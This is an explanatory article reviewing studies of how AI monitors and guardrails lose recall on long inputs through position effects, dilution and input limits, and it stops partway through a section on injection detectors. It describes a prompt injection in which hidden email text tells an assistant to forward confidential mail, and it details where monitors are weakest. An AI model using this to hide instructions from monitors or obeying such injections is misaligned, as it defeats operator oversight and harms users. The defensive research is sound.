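# Do monitors miss harmful content because of where it sits in a long input?

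## What does a monitor read, and how can a long input defeat it?

A monitor is an automated system that reads text and decides whether to flag it. An AI assistant that summarises web pages, answers email or works through a folder of files takes in untrusted content, which is text from sources the assistant's operator does not control. Companies that run these assistants therefore place monitors between the assistant and the outside world. Most untrusted content is harmless, but some contains material the operator wants to stop, and some contains commands meant for the assistant itself.

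A command of that kind is a prompt injection, an instruction placed in untrusted content to make a language model do something its user did not ask for. In an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a user asks an assistant to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, contains white text that the user cannot see but the assistant processes. The text is an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address.

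Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traces the weakness to how language models work. A model predicts the next token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one) from all the text so far. Nothing inside the model separates data from instructions, the agency explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The NCSC doubts that anyone will ever remove the problem completely, which is a reason to check the text separately before the assistant acts on it.

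### From web page to verdict

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for assistants that operate a web browser, such as one asked to summarise a long forum discussion. The assistant works in a loop. At each step, its language model either reports back to the user or issues a tool call, a structured request such as "navigate" or "read the page", which the browser carries out before returning the result. Developers mark in advance every tool that can bring in untrusted content, such as one that fetches pages or opens emails. A tool that only does arithmetic generally isn't marked. Whatever a marked tool returns goes to the monitor, including the forum discussion. A complex task can take hundreds of tool calls, and each call to a marked tool triggers a new check.

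The system first strips out any AI-generated summaries or annotations, leaving the raw text. Zhang and colleagues do this because a summarising model may favour the opening of a page or drop material that looks irrelevant. The page's author could therefore put an instruction where the summary would leave it out, and a monitor that read only the summary would miss it.

Next the system counts the page's tokens. If the count exceeds a fixed limit, the system splits the page into non-overlapping chunks, and the monitor judges them in parallel. If the monitor judges any chunk malicious, the system treats the whole page as malicious. This "OR" rule is one form of aggregation, the step that combines many scores or verdicts into one. The system then replaces a malicious page with a placeholder that explains the block to the assistant without repeating the malicious text.

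Some operators let suspicious content through with a warning instead of blocking it. In Claude Code, a programming assistant, a scan of files, web pages and command output works this way, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. With either approach, a passage that the monitor misses reaches the assistant without a warning.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a page-retrieval feature, puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, a large documentation page at about 25,000 and a research paper in PDF at about 125,000. The tool can also truncate text that exceeds a limit set by the developer. Monitoring is weaker when the assistant reads more than the monitor does, but this truncation doesn't create that gap because the assistant never receives the missing text either.

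### The kinds of monitor

A small text classifier is a neural network that scores how likely a text is to be malicious. PromptGuard-2, an open-source family of such classifiers, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while assistants typically have billions. Zhang and colleagues measured a response time of 0.19 seconds on an ordinary processor, with no graphics chip. But PromptGuard-2 follows the design of BERT, a language model from 2018, and models in that family usually accept only about 512 tokens at once. An operator with a longer page has to divide it or leave some of it unread.

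Operators can also use a full language model as the monitor. In the simplest arrangement, they prompt it with a description of what to look for, attach the text and ask for a verdict. In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) give the monitor the user's task, the untrusted text, the assistant's response and a list of rules on what counts as an injection. The monitor must reason very briefly, then answer either "No" or "Yes" followed by the instruction it found. Other developers train a model for the job. A guardrail is a monitor trained to label a language model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails with 4 to 20 billion parameters.

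A language model can usually read a whole page at once, but this can be slow. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, took 23 to 36 seconds per page, too slow for someone waiting on a browser. Their own monitor, a smaller language model they trained on examples of injected pages, took less than one second.

An activation probe works on something other than the text. As a language model processes an input, it represents each token as a long list of numbers at every one of its layers; these are its activations. The probe is a small classifier that reads them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, take the activations from a layer near the middle of the model, compute a score for each token, combine the scores into one number and compare that number with a threshold. In the simplest design, the combined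 score is an average:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, and w is a list of weights the probe learned in training. The assistant already computes these activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes outperformed language-model monitors at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes monitor what users type to Google's Gemini for requests for help with cyberattacks, so their accuracy may not carry over to injected web pages. The low cost should carry over if the operator has access to the assistant's internal states. An operator who rents a model through another company's interface usually lacks that access.

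These monitors can also be combined in a cascade, where a monitor that uses little compute classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a monitor that uses more. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of inputs on from a probe to a language model and got a lower error rate than with either alone, although the error bars were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also recommends probes as the first stage of a cascade, after finding that they performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors. A cascade can still miss harmful content if the probe confidently scores a long page as harmless, because the page then never reaches the language model.

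### Recall and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a monitor performs: recall, the share of harmful inputs it flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. A monitor that flagged every input would have perfect recall but be useless, so recall means little without the false-alarm rate.

Recall differs widely between monitors on the same material. On the test pages that Zhang and colleagues built, the two PromptGuard-2 classifiers flagged 21% and 22% of the injected pages, OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged about 80%, and the team's own trained monitor flagged 84%. The pages contained injections rewritten to blend into the surrounding text and harmless elements that resembled attacks. The comparison does not separate the effects of these features from each other or from the effect of page length, so the classifiers' low recall cannot be attributed to length alone.

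Most classifiers and probes return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the monitor flags an input. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1% and expected significantly higher recall at 5% or 10%. A prompted language model gives the operator less control because it typically returns only a yes or no.

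Anthropic's figures for another part of Claude Code, a monitor that judges the assistant's actions, illustrate the trade-off between misses and false alarms. A fast first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage to review everything the first had flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 dangerous actions.

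Harmful pages are rare, so even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct flags. If 100 out of 100,000 pages contain an injection, a monitor with 84% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 84 of the injected pages and 999 of the harmless ones, so only about one flag in thirteen is correct. Any remedy for long inputs that makes the monitor check more pieces of text must be judged on the extra false alarms as well as the extra computing.

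### Three ways to miss a passage

The target passage is the harmful text or instruction that the monitor should flag, and the filler is the harmless text around it. A monitor can miss the target passage in a long input for three reasons.

A monitor may never read the harmful passage in a long input, either because the passage lies beyond the monitor's input limit or because an earlier step dropped it. The monitor then flags the input only if something else in it causes an alarm. Better training cannot help the monitor detect a passage it never receives.

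A monitor may receive every token of an input but detect a harmful passage less often in some places than in others. This position effect is a change in recall when the same passage moves within an input of the same length.

Filler can also cause dilution, a loss of recall that occurs because the target passage makes up a smaller share of the input. Suppose the averaging probe flags any input with an average score above zero, and each token of a 50-token passage scores +10 while each token of filler scores −1. The average is +0.1 in a 500-token input, which the probe flags, but −0.89 in a 5,000-token input, so the probe misses the same passage. Kramár and colleagues designed one of their probes to use the highest token scores instead of an average to prevent this kind of dilution. Language models do not average this simply, but Wang and colleagues list reduced effectiveness on longer contexts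 among the main limitations of existing injection detectors.

The causes need different remedies, so a tester has to know which one is responsible. The invented figures below show how a tester could tell them apart, using a single 50-token passage and a monitor that reads its whole input.

| Input | Length in tokens | Where the passage sits | Passage's share of the input | Recall (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
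| A | 1,000 | Beginning | 5% | 90% |
| B | 1,000 | Middle | 5% | 70% |
| C | 1,000 | End | 5% | 85% |
| D | 10,000 | Beginning | 0.5% | 60% |
| E | 1,000 | Repeated throughout | 100% | 95% |
| F | 10,000 | Repeated throughout | 100% | 90% |

Inputs A, B and C have the same length and contain the same passage, which makes up 5% of each. Only the passage's position differs, so the 20-point gap in recall between A and B is a position effect. The lowest of the three recall figures, 70%, is the worst-position recall at that length. This is the relevant figure when someone else chooses where the passage goes.

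Between A and D, the passage stays at the very beginning and the tester adds filler after it. Recall falls by 30 points even though the position doesn't change. Some of that loss might come from length alone, since a monitor trained on short texts could do worse on any long one. Inputs E and F test this because they contain only copies of the passage. From E to F, the input grows tenfold, the harmful share stays at 100%, and recall drops by only 5 points. Dilution therefore accounts for up to 25 of the 30 points lost between A and D. Dilution's effect could be smaller, because 200 copies give the monitor 200 chances to detect the passage, which may hide some of the effect of length.

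Chen and colleagues followed this plan, placing each passage at one of five positions, from the start to the end, in inputs of eight fixed lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. The filler came from Wikipedia, and they discarded any piece that any of several guardrails marked unsafe, so that the filler itself would not trigger alarms. As a control, they filled the entire input with repeated harmful passages, and recall fell much less than it did with filler.

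A limit on how much a monitor reads can look like a position effect. If the monitor in the table silently read only the first 512 tokens, recall would stay at 90% for A and collapse for B and C, which would look like extreme neglect of the middle and the end. Recall would also stay at 90% for D, because the added filler lies beyond the point where the monitor stops reading. That result would reveal the cut-off. A tester should therefore check how many tokens the monitor received before drawing conclusions about position.

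Some published comparisons change several things at once. In *Classifier Context Rot*, which examines language models that monitor the transcripts of AI agents, obvious attacks were much harder to detect in the middle of a long transcript than in a short one. That drop matters in practice, but this comparison alone cannot show how much position, dilution and length each contributed to it.

### A page of 32,768 tokens

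The comparisons that follow use one example, in which an assistant opens a forum page of 32,768 tokens, somewhat longer than Anthropic's figure for a large documentation page. Somewhere in the comments is a target passage of 50 tokens, about two sentences. The assistant reads the entire page. The monitor reads 512 tokens at a time, and the operator can run it on any part of the page as often as the budget allows.

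One 512-token reading covers 1.6% of the page. The target passage makes up only 0.15% of the page, but nearly 10% of any reading that contains all of it. The operator does not know where the passage is, or whether this page has one.

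## Do current language models still neglect the middle of a long input?

The 32,768-token forum page fits within the input limits of recent language models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports limits of 1.05 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and 1 million for Anthropic's Claude models, about thirty times the length of the page. But a model can accept a text and still use some parts less well than others. Most research on this concerns general tasks such as answering questions, where the tester knows the correct answer and can choose where in the text to put it.

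### The U-shaped curve of 2023

The idea that language models neglect the middle comes largely from one set of experiments. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered in a Wikipedia paragraph. The model received that paragraph and 9, 19 or 29 others, which were the passages a search system ranked most relevant among those without the answer. The question came last. The researchers moved the answer paragraph to different places in the list and recorded how often the model's reply contained a correct answer. An input with 20 paragraphs was about 2,950 tokens long, a little more than an average web page.

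Given 20 paragraphs, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the paragraph containing the answer came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no paragraphs at all, the model answered 56.1% correctly from memory, which is more than when the answer came tenth.

The answer's position affected the other models to different degrees. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 scored between 55.9% and 60.1% wherever the answer was. LongChat-13B, an open model, fell from 68.6% when the answer was at the beginning to 52.5% when it was in fifteenth place, and hardly recovered when it was at the end. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer input limit had almost the same curve as the standard version, so a higher limit didn't make the model better at using what it read. GPT-4 was more accurate than the rest on a sample of 500 questions, but it also did worst when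 the answer was in the middle.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models struggled with the middle because the search system had chosen other paragraphs that looked relevant. Replacing these with random Wikipedia paragraphs raised every model's accuracy, but the models still had trouble with the middle. The team also tried a much simpler task, looking up one entry in a long list of random codes. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while the long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position in a list of 300 entries. Putting the request both before and after the list raised that model's accuracy to 100%. The same change made little difference to question answering.

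Later work shows that an operator can't assume a given model is weakest in the middle of a long input. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally favoured the most recent text and often handled text in the middle better than text at the start. In *Prefilling-dLLM*, Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which drafts a whole reply and refines it instead of writing one token after another. It was equally accurate at all positions in inputs of up to about 4,000 tokens, but in longer inputs it favoured text near the reply.

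### Small gaps in question answering

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the question-answering design with newer models. Each input contained 20 documents, and the one with the answer came first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. The researchers drew the other 19 at random and used 500 questions in each of four languages. The eight models they tested included Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

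They measured the effect of position by subtracting each model's lowest accuracy from its highest:

gap = accuracy at the best position − accuracy at the worst position

By this measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap in 2023 was 75.8 − 53.8 = 22 percentage points. Averaged over the four languages, the gap Li and colleagues found was 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 points for GPT-5.2. The figures aren't strictly comparable with those from 2023, because the questions and the other documents differ, but a fall from 22 points to about 2 is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

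Chance inflates this measure, because the highest and lowest of five scores will usually differ slightly even if position has no effect. GPT-5.2's average gap is 11 questions out of 500, so it may be mostly noise. Most of the models still did slightly better when the answer was near the beginning or the end, which suggests that the U-shaped curve has become shallower but hasn't quite disappeared.

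Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to position, but their question-answering results support this mainly for the step up from the smallest model. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4, which has 200 times as many parameters, both had an average gap of 4.1 points.

The gaps were somewhat wider in other languages. Across all eight models, they averaged 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. DeepSeek-V4's gap grew from 2.7 points in English to 6.2 in Arabic, although GPT-5.2 had its smallest gap, 1.2 points, in Arabic. The languages differed more in a separate multiple-choice test, where the researchers moved the correct option among four positions. GPT-5.2's gap there was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Those inputs were short, so the result is more about the order of options than the length of a text, but it shows that testing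 only in English can miss a weakness that appears in another language.

Li and colleagues also switched on the reasoning modes of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, in which the model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Accuracy became more even across positions, and they describe reasoning models as almost immune to position bias. To find out why, they examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. In about two thirds of them, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or had overlooked the most relevant one. The drawback is that reasoning takes more time and computing power.

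### Large losses when the filler resembles the task

Five months earlier, *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had reported far larger losses. Its test, the Context Rot Evaluation (unrelated to *Classifier Context Rot*), put a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end, but not at the beginning, of an input of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The filler was other mathematics problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and news articles. Each combination of model, position, length and filler had 50 test problems.

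Among five older models, the worst results were close to total failure. With 64,000 tokens of worked solutions as filler, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle, a loss of 88 points. At 8,000 tokens it lost only 12 points. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model, fell from 94% to zero at 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2, with its reasoning mode on, lost nothing at any length with this filler.

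Unrelated prose lowered accuracy much less. MiMo-v2-Flash solved every problem placed in the middle of 64,000 tokens of unrelated prose, and three of the five older models stayed within 4 points of their end-position accuracy at all lengths. Qwen 2.5-7B was the clear exception, losing about 30 points at the two longer lengths.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues then tested four newer models with the two mathematical fillers. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy when the problem moved from the end to the middle.

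| Model | Worked solutions, 8K | 32K | 64K | Unanswered problems, 8K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −2 | −4 | −32 | −16 | −18 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −16 | −32 | −56 | −44 | −54 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −20 | −38 | −34 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | +2 | −36 | −40 | −50 |

Three of the four models' scores hardly changed with worked solutions, but all four models lost between 16 and 56 points with unanswered problems. The loss did not always grow with length.

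With 50 problems, the margin of error on each figure can reach about 14 points either way. When the team repeated one condition for DeepSeek-V3.2 with a new random draw, its accuracy in the middle rose from 76% to 90%. But all twelve results for unanswered problems point in the same direction, and most are too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

### What the wrong answers reveal

The team compared the older models' wrong answers with the correct answers to the filler problems. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because many answers to school problems are small whole numbers. The 22% figure gives only a rough idea of how many, because the models made few mistakes when the target problem was at the end.

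The type of filler affected what kind of mistake a model made. With 8,000 tokens of worked solutions as filler and the target problem in the middle, all of Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers matched the answer to the last filler problem, which was printed just before the model had to reply. When the filler was unanswered problems, 57% of wrong answers matched the answer to some filler problem, but only 5% matched the last one. This filler contained no answers to copy, so the model had probably solved a filler problem instead of the target.

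Another test repeated the target problem within the input. At 8,000 tokens, with one copy in the middle and another at the end, all nine models scored within 4 points of their usual accuracy for a problem at the end. This confirms that they could solve the problems, but it is weak evidence of how well they use the middle, because the copy at the end could have been enough.

The more informative result comes from placing both copies in the middle, which raised accuracy in eight of the nine models, by between 4 and 52 points. Moonshot's Kimi k2.5 went from 40% to 92%, while Qwen 2.5-7B stayed at 4%. This suggests that distance from the end isn't the whole problem, because if it were, a second copy in the middle should have helped little. A plausible explanation is that the repetition made the target problem stand out from the others.

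Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly reflect interference from similar questions rather than position. Another of their results also suggests interference. When the filler consisted of unanswered science questions, three models scored 28 to 46 points lower on a science question than they did with no filler, even though that question was at the end.

### How both studies can be right

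Li and colleagues always put the question at the end, so the task was clear and only the answer's location changed. In the mathematics test, the question itself moved, so the model first had to identify which of many problems to solve. A problem just before the reply is a more obvious candidate than one in the middle of a hundred similar problems.

The two studies also used different filler. Random documents rarely compete with the one that contains the answer, whereas every unanswered problem is a possible target. The studies' results are most similar when their conditions are most similar. With unrelated prose as filler, most of the older models in the mathematics test had position effects about as small as those that Li and colleagues found.

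Length explains some of the remaining difference. Twenty documents probably come to a few thousand tokens, while MiMo-v2-Flash collapsed among worked solutions only at 64,000. But length can't be the main reason in every case. DeepSeek-V4, which both studies tested, had a gap of 2.7 points in English question answering but lost 32 points among unanswered problems at only 8,000 tokens. Its reasoning mode was off in the first result and on in the second, so the near-immunity that Li and colleagues attribute to reasoning does not extend to every task.

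Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on finding one sentence hidden in essays or research papers, at eight input lengths and 11 positions. The sentence's position made no notable difference, but accuracy fell as the input grew. It fell faster when the sentence was less similar in meaning to the question, and adding one similar but wrong sentence lowered it further. In one example, the model had to find the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the wrong sentence gave advice from a college professor.

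Position mattered again when Chroma asked models to copy a long series of one repeated word that contained a single different word. The models were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning. Chroma makes search tools for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

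How well a model uses a passage in the middle of the forum page probably depends on the surrounding comments as well as the passage's position. Comments on one topic resemble each other more than random Wikipedia paragraphs do, so a test padded only with unrelated prose could make a model look more reliable than it would be on the forum page.

### The newest models

Neither study included the models that appeared in the autumn of 2026. Results by position for leading models are also hard to find in developers' publications. Zhang, Huang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-input tests in the main results tables for the four newer models they studied and found none of them.

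Developers do publish an overall score on long inputs. In one common test, which OpenAI calls MRCR, the model receives a long conversation containing several very similar requests and must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. The hardest version in common use has eight such requests. The test therefore includes the kind of lookalike material that caused trouble in the mathematics problems.

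Scores on this version have risen quickly. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), published in March, lists 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at 1 million tokens, 24.5% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro at the same length, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and 1 million tokens. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in that range and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

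Scores from different companies may not be comparable. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) found that developers had used different versions of such tests, including one that outsiders could not obtain. The rise from 36.6% to 96.3% is easier to interpret because both models are OpenAI's, although a change to the test could still explain part of it.

A model that scores 100% has no weak position among those tested, but one that scores 96.3% could still do much worse at a few positions. If all its errors fell within one tenth of the positions, its score there would be 63%. Even so, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs at least eight times as long as the forum page, which is strong evidence that the best models can now find a specified item almost anywhere in a text of that size.

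In the conversation test, the model is asked to retrieve a named item that is always present, whereas a monitor has to look for any kind of harmful content in an input that may contain none.

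## How much do monitors miss in long inputs, and where?

Chen and colleagues measured how well guardrails do this open-ended search, using the positions and lengths described earlier. The passages were requests to a chatbot or replies from one, taken from 17 public collections of safety tests. The results therefore apply more directly to monitors that look for harmful content than to monitors that look for prompt injections.

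The main test contained 17,600 inputs with a harmful passage and 12,800 with a harmless one. The 15 guardrail configurations came from 13 models. Two of these models, both in the Qwen3Guard series, can return a third verdict, "controversial", so each has a strict configuration that counts that verdict as unsafe and a loose one that counts it as safe.

### Recall by length

The table gives recall for eight configurations and the average for all 15. The last two columns give the false-alarm rate in the shortest and longest inputs. All figures are percentages.

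| Guardrail | Recall, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False alarms, 256 words | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84 | 82 | 81 | 79 | 69 | 19 | 20 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92 | 89 | 87 | 74 | 50 | 33 | 22 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88 | 85 | 80 | 63 | 33 | 15 | 5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83 | 78 | 70 | 50 | 32 | 11 | 5 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66 | 38 | 26 | 16 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
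| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (loose) | 57 | 44 | 39 | 31 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86 | 76 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 43 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41 | 22 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Average of all 15 | 73 | 61 | 44 | 31 | 23 | 13 | 12 |

Average recall fell by 50 percentage points. More than half of that drop had occurred by 4,096 words, a little over twice the length of an average web page. The forum page is roughly 25,000 words long, which puts it between the two longest inputs in the table. Average recall on those two inputs was 31% and 23%.

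As inputs grew longer, the average false-alarm rate hardly changed, but it rose for four configurations and fell for others. Chen and colleagues attribute the increases to outputs that did not follow the required format, which they counted as wrong answers. At 32,768 words, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuardV3's did not follow the format. An operator could treat such outputs as warnings, which would catch some of the harmful inputs that are now missed but would also block many harmless ones.

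The other 11 configurations flagged fewer harmless inputs as well as fewer harmful ones. ShieldGemma, for example, labelled every input safe at 16,384 words and above. Google built it on Gemma 2, which has an input limit of about 8,000 tokens, so it may not have processed those inputs properly. When a monitor has only become more likely to answer "safe", an operator who can lower its threshold may regain some of the lost recall.

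Qwen3Guard-Gen allows a rough check on this, because its strict and loose configurations act as two thresholds on the same model. In 256-word inputs, the loose configuration had a recall of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. At 32,768 words, the strict configuration had a recall of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. At a comparable false-alarm rate, the model therefore lost about 23 points of recall, which is less than half of the 54 points that the strict configuration lost but still a large drop.

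### Other kinds of filler

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six guardrails with other filler, because forum comments do not read like encyclopedia articles. Average recall fell from 69% to 27% with real chatbot conversations as filler, from 84% to 49% with computer code, and from 72% to 39% with Chinese Wikipedia articles. With English Wikipedia, recall for the same six guardrails had fallen by about 50 percentage points. Each new figure is based on about 50 harmful passages, so the differences between fillers are less certain than the decline itself.

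Filler on the same topic as the harmful passage raised recall slightly, by an average of 1.7 to 4.5 points over random filler, depending on length. In the mathematics tests, by contrast, similar problems made the right one harder to pick out. A monitor doesn't have to pick out one particular item, and Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guardrail's internal signs of risk active. If so, the same filler could also cause false alarms on harmless discussions of the topic, so the higher recall doesn't prove that detection improved.

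### Dilution and length

The table compares the main test with the control described earlier, in which copies of the harmful passage filled the whole input.

| Content of the input | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage in harmless filler | 76% | 25% | 51 points |
| The harmful passage repeated throughout | 85% | 68% | 18 points |

The top row uses a slightly different average from the earlier table. Monitors lost 18 points as inputs got longer, even when the whole input was harmful. They lost another 33 points, about two thirds of the total loss, only when harmless text surrounded the harmful passage. Chen and colleagues attribute this additional loss to dilution.

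Recall was also lower when the passage made up a smaller share of the input. When the passage made up at least half of the words, guardrails flagged 74% of harmful prompts and 84% of harmful responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, they flagged 32% and 34%. The target passage on the forum page makes up 0.15%. But the smallest shares occur only in the longest inputs, so we can't separate the effect of dilution from that of length without the control.

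The estimate of two thirds is approximate. Repetition may hide part of the effect of length, as explained earlier. It also puts a copy at every position, so the control removes any position effect along with dilution.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) provides separate evidence that length matters without dilution. It examined a guardrail that reads a language model's internal state at the last token of an input. The guardrail compares that state with the states produced by 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples, and scores the input based on the most similar ones. Ronchetti used naturally occurring prompts with no added filler, and measured the probability that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one. A perfect monitor would reach 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

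This figure, averaged over two language models, fell from 0.74 for prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.55 for prompts of more than 1,000. Harmful material ran throughout the long prompts. A different method, which compared the text itself with the examples, did about equally well with only the first, middle or last 256 tokens. Harmless filler therefore cannot be the main reason for the fall. The choice of threshold cannot be the reason either, because the figure does not depend on one.

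Much of the problem was that all the examples were short. When Ronchetti gave the guardrail longer examples for longer prompts, the figure rose from 0.55 to 0.72. A monitor set up using only short texts may therefore fail on long ones, even those that are harmful throughout.

### Recall by position

Chen and colleagues found that guardrails did better on prompts when the passage was at the very beginning or the very end than at the three positions in between. The difference averaged 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384 words.

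The pattern was different for model responses. Recall was highest at the beginning at every length, and in long responses, recall at the end dropped to about the level of the middle. Averaged together, the two ends had almost no advantage over the middle at 256 words and an 18-point advantage at 16,384. Most of that advantage came from the beginning, whose own advantage could be nearly twice as large as the average. An operator has to give a web page to one of these guardrails as either a prompt or a response, and that choice may change where the guardrail is weakest.

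The end also lost much of its advantage in the longest prompts, with recall for a passage at the very end falling from 55% at 16,384 words to 31% at 32,768. Chen and colleagues note that unreadable outputs complicate the results at this length. Input limits may also contribute, since 32,768 English words come to more than 40,000 tokens, and software that shortens an overlong input often removes the end. Some of the apparent position effect could come from text that a guardrail never received.

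The published averages allow a rough estimate of how dilution and position combine. At 32,768 words, the ends had an advantage of 17 points, averaged over prompts and responses. Two of the five positions are ends and three are in the middle, so:

average recall = (2 × recall at the ends + 3 × recall in the middle) / 5

Recall averaged 25% and was 17 points higher at the ends than in the middle, or about 35% versus 18%. Recall for the repeated passage was 68%. For a single passage surrounded by filler, it was about 33 points lower even at the ends. Moving that passage to the middle lowered recall by another 17 points, about half of what was left.

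### Robust and failing guardrails

Individual guardrails differed greatly in their sensitivity to position. In inputs of 8,192 and 16,384 words, recall for NemotronReasoning-4B, GuardReasoner-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B was between 38 and 44 points higher at the ends than in the middle. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and PolyGuard-7B performed well at every position. WildGuard-7B and ShieldGemma-9B detected almost nothing anywhere, so their recall hardly varied with position either. Because a small gap between positions is only good if recall is high, worst-position recall is the more useful measure.

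The number of parameters does not explain these differences. PolyGuard and WildGuard each have 7 billion parameters, while the 12-billion-parameter LlamaGuard4 fell from 56% recall at 256 words to 7% at 32,768. The two robust guardrails may do better partly because they flag more inputs overall, harmful or not. Both flagged at least a fifth of the harmless inputs at 32,768 words, compared with 2% for LlamaGuard3. An operator with mostly harmless traffic might find that many false alarms unacceptable.

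Leading language models that monitor long transcripts of AI agents also miss more dangerous actions as the transcripts grow, especially in the middle. More reasoning usually helps these models, but it is less clear that reasoning helps the small guardrails. NemotronReasoning and GuardReasoner both write out reasons for their verdicts, yet they were among the guardrails most sensitive to the position of harmful content.

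### Listing every harmful sentence

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, found a different pattern across positions. They tested general-purpose language models rather than guardrails, using versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main inputs were 600- to 6,000-token numbered lists of sentences from social media posts and Wikipedia comments. The models had to return the numbers of all the sentences that were hateful, offensive or toxic, depending on the dataset.

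When the models saw one sentence at a time, their recall was between 71% and 98%, but they also flagged many harmless sentences. For example, Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic comments, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic. Recall was lower in long lists.

The researchers tested dilution by keeping the number of harmful sentences fixed and adding harmless ones, up to a total of 200. Recall fell in all three models. The models still flagged about as many sentences as were harmful, but they increasingly chose the wrong ones. An operator who checked only the number of flagged sentences could therefore miss the drop in recall.

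Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested the effect of position with lists of 1,500 tokens, or about 50 sentences. A quarter of the sentences were harmful, and all of these were placed in the first, middle or last third of the list. Recall was generally highest when they were in the first third and lowest when they were in the last. Mistral was a partial exception, doing slightly better in the middle third than in the first on two of the three collections.

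The difference in tasks could explain why the end was the worst position in this test but a good one for guardrails that judge prompts. A guardrail returns one verdict, so it only has to detect the passage once. The models in this test had to write out about a dozen numbers in ascending order, and a model that stops too early leaves out the last ones. The "end" here was also the last third of the list, whereas Chen and colleagues put the passage at the very end of the input, close to where the guardrail gives its verdict.

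The type of model could also matter, because developers train guardrails to classify a message as a whole, while a general-purpose model has to infer from its instructions that it should check every sentence. Neither study tested these explanations. The position test also used only one fairly short input length, and its inputs contained far more harmful text than the forum page, so it provides little evidence about whether monitors miss a single harmful passage in a long document.

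In both studies, performance was strong when the content was at the beginning of the input. Performance at the end was strong or weak depending on the task, the model and the input length, so an operator cannot assume that one monitor's results will hold for another.

### Prompt injections in long documents

Wang and colleagues compared five existing injection detectors on six collections of long documents, including code, government reports, news articles and research papers. They recorded how often an assistant carried out an injected instruction despite the detector. They also measured how well the assistant did the user's task without an attack, because a detector that blocks harmless documents stops the assistant from doing that task.

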